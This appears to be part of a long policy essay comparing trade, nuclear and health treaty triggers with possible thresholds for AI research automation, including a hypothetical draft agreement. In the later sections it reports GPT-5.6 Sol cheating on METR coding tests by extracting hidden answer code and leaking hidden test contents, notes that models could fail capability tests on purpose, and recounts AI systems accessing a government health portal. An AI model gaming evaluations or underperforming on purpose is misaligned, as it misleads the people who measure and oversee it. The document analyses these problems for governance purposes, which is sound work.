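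The second question was easy to answer because Russia had introduced the restrictions between November 2014 and July 2016. On the third, the panel called Russia's account of its interests "minimally satisfactory" and accepted it because the situation was so close to war.

Ukraine's best argument, which concerned the fourth question, was that Russia was punishing it for a trade agreement with the European Union. Ukraine and the EU had begun to apply the agreement on the same day in January 2016 that the detour through Belarus became compulsory. The panel agreed that the restrictions were a direct response to the agreement, but said that Ukraine's turn towards the EU was also connected to the conflict. Because restricting cargo across a border in a conflict zone was not an implausible security measure, the panel left Russia to judge whether the restrictions were necessary, and ruled in its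 favour. The panel added that in normal times Ukraine would have had a good initial case that the restrictions broke the GATT's rules on transit.

The panel also held that it did not matter who was responsible for the emergency, so Russia could rely on a crisis it had largely created by annexing Crimea. General international law is stricter about the comparable plea of necessity, which a state cannot make if it contributed to the danger. But a trade panel that assigned blame for a war would have given governments another reason to reject its authority.

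The test is harder to pass without a conflict. In 1975 Sweden limited imports of shoes and boots, arguing that it needed its own industry in case of war. No panel ruled on the quotas, and Sweden soon dropped them. They would almost certainly have failed the first question of the 2019 test, since Sweden faced no war or emergency.

### What a tribunal looks for when it tests good faith

When a clause lets a state decide for itself whether a condition has been met, the main remaining limit is that the state must decide in good faith. Few governments admit in writing that a security claim is a pretext, so tribunals have to rely on less direct evidence.

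Official records from the time help a state defend its decision. Russia showed that it had adopted the 2016 restrictions under a law that lets its president act against foreign threats on the advice of his security council. The panel accepted this as evidence that Russian officials had seen a threat. France's position would have been stronger if it had given its reasons in the letter of refusal instead of waiting to give them in court.

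Tribunals also look at how well the measure fits the threat. Saudi Arabia cut off relations with Qatar in 2017, and Qatar later complained that the Saudis were letting a pirate broadcaster, beoutQ, steal Qatari sports channels. The treaty on intellectual property has the same security exception as the GATT. In 2020 a panel accepted that there was an emergency, and that stopping Qatari companies from hiring Saudi lawyers could plausibly be part of ending contact with Qatar. But it saw no connection between Saudi security and a failure to prosecute pirates, so Saudi Arabia lost on that point.

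A state's other behaviour can count against its claim that a condition has been met, for example if it still buys the goods it calls dangerous from the same country by another route. Such evidence is rarely decisive. Ukraine showed that some trade was still crossing parts of its border with Russia, but the panel did not think this undermined Russia's claim.

Several governments proposed different standards in the Russian case. Ukraine wanted the panel to ask whether Russia could reasonably have concluded that the restrictions were necessary. Singapore would have allowed little more than a check that Russia had not acted capriciously. The panel adopted a standard closer to Singapore's.

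A test this lenient catches careless or blatant abuse, but a government with competent lawyers can usually find a plausible link between a measure and some threat. Article XXI also lets a state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, so a panel may never see the best evidence on either side. Requiring a real emergency is therefore a much stronger safeguard than requiring good faith.

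### Steel tariffs and the missing appeal body

In 2018 President Donald Trump put tariffs of 25% on foreign steel and 10% on aluminium, on the ground that imports threatened national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The United States maintained that WTO panels could not review its security claim. Johnson's *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings* reports that the United States also argued that the world's oversupply of steel was an emergency in international relations.

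The panels rejected this in December 2022. Third World Network reports that they found no war or emergency, ruled that the tariffs broke GATT rules, and recommended that the United States bring them into line. They did not have to decide whether the American security claim was sincere. The same month, another panel found that the political situation in Hong Kong was not grave enough to justify an American rule requiring goods from there to be labeled as Chinese in origin.

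The US trade office responded to the steel rulings on the day they came out, saying that national security issues "cannot be reviewed in WTO dispute settlement" and that this had been the American position for over 70 years (USTR, 2022).

Under WTO rules, a panel's ruling does not bind the losing state while an appeal is pending. The Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocks new appointments. In January 2023 the United States appealed the steel rulings to it. *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*, a law firm's briefing, concluded that this put the cases on hold indefinitely. In 2025 the second Trump administration raised both tariffs to 50% for most countries.

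Some governments retaliated without waiting for a ruling. China put extra duties on American goods in 2018, and the United States challenged them. CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* describes the result as the first American win after the four losses on steel. WTO panels had now ruled against both the original tariffs and the retaliation, and China had no working legal route to get the original tariffs removed.

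The United States blocked the selection of new WTO appeal judges for the 100th time on 25 September 2026 (McLoone, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*, 2026). By that month, the head of the WTO's legal division had counted 25 appeals "into the void", four of them in the past year (Mail & Guardian, *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO*, 2026).

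Other members have set up a substitute in which arbitrators hear their appeals. After Cambodia joined, it had 62 members, covering 60.4% of world trade (The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*). China and the EU belong to it, but the United States does not, so it cannot hear appeals in the steel cases. In The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026), the WTO's head urges Indonesia to join and insists that the system still works because members keep bringing new disputes.

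### The American proposal to end review

*Further Perspectives on WTO Reform*, which the United States circulated in March 2026, proposes an official interpretation of Article XXI. Each member would decide for itself whether its action was necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances existed. A panel would only note that the member had invoked the exception. Russia had asked the panel in the transit case for much the same thing.

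The paper mainly argues that security disputes are political, that they damage a trade organization, and that litigating them is futile because no government will withdraw a measure it considers essential to its security. The last argument has some support, since the United States did not comply with the Nicaragua judgment or the steel rulings. But it is weaker coming from the government that refused to comply, and it does not show that every other state would do the same.

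An earlier American proposal, made by the Biden administration in December 2024, would also have ended review, but it pointed to "non-violation" claims as the remedy, according to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026). A country can bring such a claim when a measure, even a lawful one, takes away a trade benefit it had reason to expect. A panel could then assess the loss without judging the security claim, and the affected country could win compensation or withdraw benefits of its own. The American delegate told Australia something similar in 1947. Invoking the exception would at least have a consequence, though a rich country might willingly accept it. The March 2026 paper does not mention the remedy, and the blog post leaves open whether it is still on offer.

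An official interpretation needs the support of three-quarters of the WTO's members, or 125 of 166. Trade ministers met in Cameroon later in March. The American ambassador afterwards told the other members that his government was disappointed with the results (Barloon (2026), in *WTO General Council Meeting*). By autumn, reform talks were still moving more slowly than the WTO's head wanted.

### From the state's own judgment to an outside decision

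| Trigger or exception | Who judges the condition | What an outside body can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty | The departing state | Nothing; other states can only object |
| Iran snapback | The notifying state, by its own belief | No court has a role; Council members dispute whether the notice was valid |
| Reactor accident notification | The state where the accident happened | The whole test, but only between states that have not opted out |
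| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | The accusing state | Whether the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty |
| Refusal of legal assistance, France and Djibouti | The refusing state | Good faith, and whether the state gave reasons |
| GATT Article XXI, as panels read it | A panel for the emergency; the state for necessity | The emergency, the timing and the plausibility of the link |
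| 1956 treaty between the United States and Nicaragua | The International Court of Justice | Everything, including necessity |
| International health emergency | WHO's Director-General | Everything; the affected state gives its view but has no veto |

### Is it better to let states judge for themselves?

Powerful states are more likely to accept a duty if they keep control of the exception. The 2019 panel described the GATT's escape clauses as flexibility that the founders thought necessary for "the widest possible acceptance" of the agreement. Later practice supports this, since many bilateral and regional trade agreements have self-judging security clauses. But it is hard to say how many states would have stayed out of the GATT under a stricter clause. The first American draft for a world trade organization, in 1946, would even have let some disputes about security measures go to the International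 Court of Justice, though negotiators removed that option the following year.

For a long time, self-judging wording did not lead to widespread abuse. The 2019 panel surveyed members' past uses of the wartime exception and found that most involved armed conflict or an acute crisis. Governments probably held back because any of them could be the next target of a dubious claim. This restraint depended on the largest economies also holding back, and the steel tariffs showed how much damage one of them could do when it stopped.

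Court review has also failed against powerful states. During the Nicaragua case, the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction, and it later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. It also ended its 1956 treaty with Nicaragua. In 2018 it announced its withdrawal from a similar treaty with Iran, on the same day the Court issued an interim order against it. A government that expects rulings against it may refuse to sign, or sign only with a reservation that excludes court review.

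The mixed reading of Article XXI seems the most defensible of these arrangements. Outsiders decide whether there is an emergency, which they can judge from public evidence, and the state decides how much protection it needs. This reading would have allowed most past uses of the wartime exception but not the steel tariffs. Its weakness is that the panels adopted it seventy years after the text was written, over the objection of a founding member that says it never agreed to review. New treaties could avoid that dispute by stating who decides each part of the condition, though a few governments might then decline to join.

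## How well do nuclear and health triggers fit AI capability thresholds?

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, declared that it had crossed a milestone in AI research automation. Anthropic's own safety policy sets the milestone, which binds nobody else but works much like a trigger a treaty might use.

Anthropic's threshold has two conditions, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic must observe or expect its AI to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing research rather than from more computing power or other inputs. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an 80,000 Hours article based on a podcast, reports that by the time Anthropic meets these conditions, it plans to have made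 its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

| | Reactor accident | Outbreak | Milestone in AI research automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event or level | An event, often datable to the hour | Cases that grow from an unknown first infection | A gradual rise in speed or in the share of work |
| Outside detection | Air filters in other countries | Doctors, travellers and foreign laboratories | Very little, unless the company opens its records |
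| Agreed measure | Radioactivity | Confirmed cases and deaths | None yet |
| Incentive to report | Weak, because of embarrassment | Weak, because of lost trade and tourism | Mixed |
| Time to act | Hours or days | Days or weeks | Probably months |

### On what day did Anthropic cross the line?

The point at which AI speeds up Anthropic's research by a factor of 2 is much harder to date than the Chernobyl explosion. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on the models it had in mid-July, which stated that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a non-profit in California that tests AI models, disagreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which said those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

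In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, replied on 6 November that Anthropic seemed to have met it already. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day's declaration was based on what the company expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the documentation concerns a single model and the declaration concerns where the company's research is going.

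The crossing could therefore have happened at any time from July onwards, or it may not have happened yet. This uncertainty would make a treaty duty with a 24-hour deadline hard to apply. Outbreaks pose a milder version of the same problem, as when Ebola circulated undetected in the Congo in 2026. The health regulations avoid this by starting the 24 hours when officials finish their assessment, and an AI rule could likewise start the period from a dated finding.

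A forecast can also be a legitimate trigger, since the 1986 nuclear convention covers releases that are only likely. But engineers know far more about what happens to a reactor without cooling than anyone knows about a model that doesn't exist yet. A rate of progress can fall again, so drafters would have to decide whether the duty ends if the pace drops from 2.1 times the old rate to 1.8.

### What outsiders can see

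Radioactive particles cross borders whether or not a government reports them. Research automation leaves few such traces, because it depends on how people and AI systems divide work inside a company.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and none of the measured work had reached AL5. A Reuters report in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the starting point as 1% in March.

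IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records made in July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each task, and separate Claude models then rated how automated it was.

Anthropic thus used its own models to judge how much work its models do. Independent raters might have put the share well above or below 26%. The rise since February is probably more reliable than the August figure, provided the company rated both months the same way, because a constant bias would affect both. No outside body could confirm either number without access to the records.

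METR got that kind of access, by invitation. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews, and studied data on test scores, computing power and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that, on tasks with clear goals, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

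Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Outsiders also could not have tested the most capable models behind these findings. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they were unreleased internal models, three of which finished training between July and October.

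*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes public evidence on research automation as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Health officials have more evidence to go on, because an outbreak fills hospitals and travellers carry it abroad.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR's time horizon is one attempt to express a model's capability as a single number. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then estimates the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person two hours, however long the model itself runs.

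In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work that secretly revealed what the hidden tests would check. The model's horizon depends heavily on what METR does with these attempts:

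| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond the range METR trusts |

Suppose a treaty set its trigger at 40 hours, a normal working week. The same test results would not activate the duty under METR's standard scoring rule, but would under either of the other two. The standard rule is sensible because a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task. However, it may understate what the model could do without cheating. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

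METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on the general trend and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models and would not make fully automated AI research possible.

Estimates of acceleration vary widely too. Scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave METR figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Both ranges include Anthropic's threshold of 2. In informal polls and interviews, employees told METR that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Individuals could gain twelvefold while the company's pace only doubles if slow experiments still hold up the work, but the gap shows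 how much the estimate depends on the choice of measure.

Nuclear and health triggers don't set numerical thresholds either, but officials can apply their loose wording because they agree on the underlying facts. Two laboratories that test the same air filter should get similar readings, even if their governments disagree about whether the reading matters. AI capability tests don't yet produce equally settled results.

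### Who gains from admitting a milestone?

A government that reports an outbreak may lose trade, and one that reports a reactor accident admits to a failure. An AI company that reports a milestone is also advertising its product. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, and faster progress would please many investors. A company can also be sued if its prospectus leaves out a serious risk. Both may help explain why Anthropic announced the threshold crossing in an amendment to its prospectus.

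The August risk report suggests an opposite temptation for any company or government, which is to round down when a higher number would bring new duties. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public text with the private version that METR read. The private version put the acceleration just below a factor of 2 but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so "not yet by a factor of 2" was defensible. But METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026).

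Detailed reports on AI could help others speed up their own research, a risk that accident reports mostly don't carry. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the redactions partly because the evidence was commercially sensitive, but also because it might give others a "road map" for going faster. That argument suits the company, though it is not obviously wrong. A country that learns exactly how a rival's laboratory doubled its pace might be able to copy it, whereas knowing which isotopes are in a plume doesn't help anyone build a better reactor. Governments under a treaty would worry about this more than companies do, since they would be telling a rival state how far ahead they are.

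### Half a year against a year

The share of work led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in about six months. An adjustment under the Montreal Protocol takes about a year, so if governments had proposed a limit under such a procedure in February 2026, it would not have bound anyone until early 2027. By METR's estimate, Anthropic would by then have made as much progress as it previously made in about two years.

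Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his essay, reports that Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and keeps each new model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Without an extension, even 90 days is about a quarter of the time an ozone adjustment takes.

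Nuclear and health alerts are fast enough for AI capability thresholds, though. WHO's head declared the 2026 Ebola emergency two days after the Congo announced the outbreak. A research programme that accelerates over several months leaves more time for a notice than a reactor that may leak within hours. The difficulty comes after the notice, if governments still have to negotiate what it requires.

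They may not be able to count on a natural slowdown for that time. METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would take effect within twelve months. It added that its view had changed during the assessment and that it might have missed some bottlenecks.

### What the older regimes offer

Mengesha focuses more on what people do once a trigger is met than on exactly where the trigger lies. He finds three useful features in the nuclear, health and critical-infrastructure regimes: advance commitments to notify and coordinate, procedures that work together, and standing forums where officials can compare information.

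Each regime has its own way of helping participants coordinate. The health regulations require reports by a deadline, so that every government knows the others have had the same warning. The IAEA has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so officials don't have to argue about terms during an emergency. In the United States, a designated federal agency brings together the owners and operators in each sector of critical infrastructure, such as energy.

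Mengesha sees three differences with AI. First, harms from a general-purpose technology are hard to classify. For example, if a model partly escaped its developer's control but didn't improve itself, it would be unclear which kind of emergency that was. Second, the potential damage is growing while the time to respond is shrinking, so institutions may not be able to learn from small failures first. Third, the older regimes built trust over decades, often after a disaster had persuaded governments to act, whereas he wants AI arrangements in place before a disaster.

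The point about blurred edges applies to diseases too. National officials and experts often disagree about which outbreaks count, yet the alert system has kept working. His point about timing is harder to answer. Governments acted on nuclear accidents after Chernobyl and on new diseases after SARS. They have much less experience agreeing on duties for a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

### Cooperation when the danger point is unknown

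Mengesha supports his case with laboratory experiments by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, who were studying climate tipping points. In their 2012 experiment, students played in groups of ten. Each player could give up to ten chips at a cost of €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Each chip given earned every player €0.05. If the group gave fewer than 150 of its 200 chips, each player lost €15.

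If the danger point is known to be 150 chips, the ten players can meet it by giving 15 chips each, at a cost of €6 per player. When the other nine do so, a player who gives less saves at most €6 and loses €15, so even a selfish player should give the full 15.

In another version, players knew only that the danger point lay between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely. Once the group has given 100 chips, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by about one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the player who gives it, and the usual return adds €0.05, for a total of €0.20. The chip costs €1, so a selfish player will not give it. The same chip is worth €2 to the group, so everyone would be better off if everyone gave.

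The students behaved much as this arithmetic predicts. Groups that knew the danger point usually avoided the loss, while those that knew only the wide range gave far too little, even though players could announce pledges beforehand. Players who were unsure how large the loss would be cooperated about as well as those who knew. The experiment therefore supports Mengesha's claim that cooperation collapses when the location of the threshold is uncertain, but not the claim that it also collapses when the consequences are uncertain.

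Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range in a second experiment, published in 2014. Cooperation was much more robust when the range was narrow and broke down once it became too wide. On the numbers above, the dividing line is a range of about 16 chips, because one more chip is then worth about €1 to the player who gives it. Better science might therefore not improve cooperation until it has greatly narrowed the uncertainty.

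If the same logic applies to AI, governments are probably on the wrong side of that line, because nobody knows what level of research automation would set off a runaway loop, or whether any level would. CSET warns that such extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

But governments negotiating a treaty are in a very different position from students playing for a few euros. The ten players were equals, did not know one another, and could not punish or pay anyone, whereas states differ enormously in power, deal with each other for decades, and can offer money or restrict trade. A fund and trade bans, which had no equivalent in the experiment, helped the Montreal Protocol's parties cut CFCs to zero without knowing of any exact point at which the ozone layer would fail. The game shows why a voluntary promise to slow down near an unknown danger would be fragile, but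 it doesn't measure how often a treaty with incentives would fail.

Negotiators can also write a precise trigger into a treaty even when scientists disagree about where the danger begins. This would settle when the obligation starts, but governments that consider the trigger arbitrary may be less willing to comply.

### Early tests and computing power

AI is easier to manage than an outbreak in one respect. Developers can test a model under supervision before it does any damage, which is not possible with a new virus. Even METR's troubled evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol gave governments some information in advance, namely that the model probably could not automate AI research.

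*International Agreements on AI Safety* cites an argument by the researcher Righetti that failing a test for a dangerous ability is more informative than passing it. A model that fails probably lacks the ability, but one that passes may still be harmless, since answering questions about biology is much easier than making a weapon. A failure could therefore be a reasonable ground for leaving a duty dormant, while a pass might justify only a closer look. However, a model may fail because of how testers word their instructions. A capable model could also in principle fail on purpose, and METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about being in a test.

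Computing power provides something closer to the air filters. Advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips from a few suppliers, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* quotes researchers who describe computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Proposed treaty thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations to train a model, a ten-thousandfold difference. Any such threshold goes out of date as programmers find ways to get the same ability from less computing, and some researchers would revise it every couple of months.

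Anthropic's rate of progress recently doubled, and METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause this. Inspectors who counted chips might therefore have seen nothing unusual. Computing power can show which companies are in a position to automate their research, which would help in deciding where to send inspectors, but it is a poor sign of how far that automation has progressed.

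### Would incidents make better triggers?

An incident trigger is closer to the nuclear model, because there is an event to date and someone outside the company whom it affects.

In June 2026 OpenAI's systems accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it on 10 September. The event fits the 1986 pattern because it happened at a particular time and its effects reached another country. A portal's owner can also check its own records for intrusions, much as Sweden detected Chernobyl's fallout with its own equipment.

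The timing is much less encouraging, because the report came 10 to 15 weeks after the access. OpenAI did not know about the access for at least the first month, and no reporting deadline could have shortened that period. After finding out, the company took between 10 and 40 days to report it. A 24-hour rule like the one for outbreaks could have removed most of this second delay, if it counted from the day the company found out and covered access to a government system even when no one could show harm.

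An incident trigger would also miss much of what worries people who want duties tied to research automation. A fairly ordinary AI system might get into a health portal without being able to do any AI research, so the trigger could fire while the feedback loop they fear is still far off. A company could also hand most of its research to AI without a reportable accident, and the trigger would not fire. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can act without such an accident, since Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted it.

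## Which parts of these triggers could an AI agreement use?

An agreement on AI research automation could take a different part from each of the older treaties. The draft below illustrates how, though nobody has proposed it and its numbers have no basis in research. In it, two rival states, Arden and Belmar, agree that both will take on stronger duties once AI systems do a stated share of the research on the most advanced AI models.

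| Part | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Event | A laboratory in either state meets at least two of four indicators: (1) AI systems lead half of its research work; (2) its models improve twice as fast as in an agreed base period, and extra computing power does not explain the gain; (3) its AI systems complete half of a secret set of month-long research tasks; (4) its AI systems start half of its experiments, by computing time, without a person's approval. The states review these numbers every six months. |
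| Detection | Laboratories measure all four every quarter, and their government reports a crossing within 24 hours of the finding. A joint office can visit each state's declared laboratories twelve times a year without giving a reason. |
| Determination | The office's director decides within ten days of a report or of a request from either state, and can do so before the expert committee meets. |
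| Default rule | If the director misses the deadline, the crossing counts as declared. The duty begins 30 days after a declaration unless both states vote to stop it. |
| Duty | Both states halt training runs above a stated size, require a person to approve every experiment, and let inspectors work inside the laboratories. |
| End | The duty ends when no laboratory has met two indicators for two quarters in a row. A state can leave the agreement on six months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardize its supreme interests. |

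### Where each part comes from

The event clause copies the World Health Organization's chart for outbreaks, which obliges a government to report if at least two of four answers are "yes". Two is a sensible number. Suppose each indicator gives a false alarm in 10% of quarters and detects a real crossing 80% of the time. If one indicator were enough, false alarms would start the duty in 34% of quarters. Requiring two cuts this to about 5% and still catches 97% of real crossings, while requiring all four would catch only 41%. These figures assume that the errors are independent, but the first two indicators both rely on the laboratory's own records, so one bad set of records could make both wrong.

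The six-monthly review comes from the Montreal Protocol, where a government that opposes a revision knows that the others could outvote it. In an agreement between two states, neither can outvote the other, so either could block every revision.

For detection, the draft starts the 24 hours at a dated finding, as the health regulations do, so a laboratory can delay the start by taking longer to reach a finding. The visits follow the European practice of inspecting troops under a yearly quota, without anyone having to make an accusation. The weakness of the visits is that Belmar's inspectors might learn how Arden's researchers got so fast.

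The director's power to act alone is modeled on the Ebola declaration of May 2026. The ten-day deadline is an addition, because WHO's Director-General has none. Appointing the director is the weak point, because two rivals must agree on one person. To avoid what happened to the UN's Iran sanctions committee, the text should keep each director in office until a successor takes over.

The default rule is the Iran deal's snapback, except that the duty binds both sides. Snapback put sanctions only on Iran, so the states that used it lost little. A duty that also binds Belmar gives it a reason not to make false accusations. That reason is weaker if Belmar is far behind, because it then loses little from a halt and gains time to catch up.

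The draft also specifies the duty in advance, as snapback did, whereas NATO's Article 5 lets each ally choose its response. Arden and Belmar would therefore know exactly what a declaration would require of them, which would give them more reason to oppose it.

The exit clause uses the Non-Proliferation Treaty's wording but requires twice as much notice. It has the same weakness, since a state that leaves keeps the models and skills it gained as a member. The drafters should at least say that a state cannot pause its notice of withdrawal and resume it later, as North Korea claimed to have done.

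### A clear crossing

On 1 March a laboratory in Arden finds that AI systems lead 58% of its research and that its models are improving 2.6 times as fast as before. Arden reports this the next day. The director declares on 4 March that the threshold has been crossed, the committee agrees a week later, and the duty begins on 3 April. In those 33 days the laboratory has made as much progress as it used to make in 86 days.

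The duty is the part that fails here. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a historical trend in which the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, if Arden and Belmar fixed the largest permitted training run two years earlier, the laboratory can now stay within the limit and train a model that would have needed nine times as much computing power then. If research has sped up, the gap would be wider still. The two states could have lowered the limit at their six-monthly reviews, but only if both had agreed.

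### A disputed measurement

Now suppose the laboratory's own raters put the share of research led by AI at 46%, while the joint office's raters put it at 54%. The best estimate of the speed-up is 2.1, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 2.7. The laboratory clearly does not meet the other two indicators. The director relies on the office's figures and declares a crossing. Arden votes to stop the duty, Belmar votes against stopping it, and the duty begins.

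The determination and the default rule both worked because a decision came on time and Arden could not veto it. The event clause fails because it gives numbers without a method. Arden can argue, much as Iran did over snapback, that the treaty does not specify whose raters count, so the declaration was void and the 30 days never began.

The two states could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance who does the rating, which figure in a range counts, and how to score a model that cheats, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. They could also try the method on old data before signing, to see when the trigger would have fired. A drawback of a detailed method is that companies with money at stake would have a reason to stay just below the trigger. Finke expects such companies to treat limits in a similar way, by working towards the formal conditions for relaxing them regardless of what those conditions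 were meant to achieve.

### A crossing that one state hides

In the last case, Arden's laboratory crosses the line and its government conceals it. If the laboratory only falsifies the records behind the first two indicators, the other two must both register the crossing for the office to detect it. On the earlier assumptions, the chance of detection falls from 97% to 64%. If Arden moves the work to a secret site, the chance may be close to zero, because the office visits only declared laboratories.

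Detection fails, and the later parts cannot make up for it. Belmar can ask for a decision from the director, who can truthfully answer within ten days that she has seen no evidence. To persuade her, Belmar would have to reveal what its spies know, which is one reason governments have avoided challenge inspections.

A hidden site would still leave traces. Scher and colleagues note that one leading AI chip of 2025 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling. They think satellites and electricity records would expose a site of that size. They also estimate that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, so rivals could notice if many of them changed jobs or stopped publishing. Their draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and cancels any contract that forbids them to speak. These methods are much better at finding a secret data centre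 than at showing how much of the research inside it is done by AI systems.

### What the published drafts borrow

None of the three main published drafts has duties that begin when a stated share of research is automated, but each uses parts of the older triggers.

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, the duties start when a model passes a threshold of computing power, which national AI safety institutes set and revise. The institutes then examine the model at intervals during its development. If they find that it poses an unacceptable risk, the states must ensure that development pauses. Much of the scheme comes from other dangerous industries. For example, developers may have to argue, with evidence, that risks stay below a set level, and inspectors could make routine or challenge visits like those under the chemical weapons treaty. It is unclear what happens while an institute is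 undecided, because the institutes "should be convinced" that a model is acceptably safe, but the pause follows only if they find that it is not.

Scher and colleagues want limits from the first day. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and requires approval for those above 10²², under a council that initially consists of the United States and China. They borrow heavily but often change the rule that made the original work:

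- The head of the technical body can tighten a threshold at once if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, and either member can veto it. Under snapback, a veto let the stricter rule take effect, whereas here it ends it.
- Challenge inspections follow the chemical weapons treaty, with entry within 24 hours instead of about five days. But the council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of itself. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the accused state has no vote.
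- A state can leave over extraordinary events on 12 months' notice. During that time it must give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips, which goes well beyond anything in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

On paper, the exit rule addresses the complaint that states can leave with the benefits. But a government leaving to build more powerful AI would probably not hand over its chips first. If it doesn't, the draft permits other states to sabotage or even bomb its data centres.

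Finke's trigger works in the opposite direction, by loosening limits. He models his plan on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties agreed to study the problem before settling on measures. The limits would apply immediately, and a new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. This gives a state that wants to be free of the limits a reason to reject every proposal and wait for the agreement to end.

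He allows exit on four months' notice, while Scher and colleagues require twelve. He bases his figure on the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far, which took about four months. He worries that a country outside the agreement could start building one, and members would need time to respond. Scher and colleagues worry more about a member leaving, and neither notice period suits both dangers.

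### Would the duty start too late, or too fast?

Some critics would reject waiting for a milestone. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will become dangerous, so governments should set cautious limits now. Once a system that can automate much of AI research exists, governments would have to control how people run it as well as limit training, and controlling use requires much more intrusive inspection. While governments wait, chips also spread, and states may build secret facilities.

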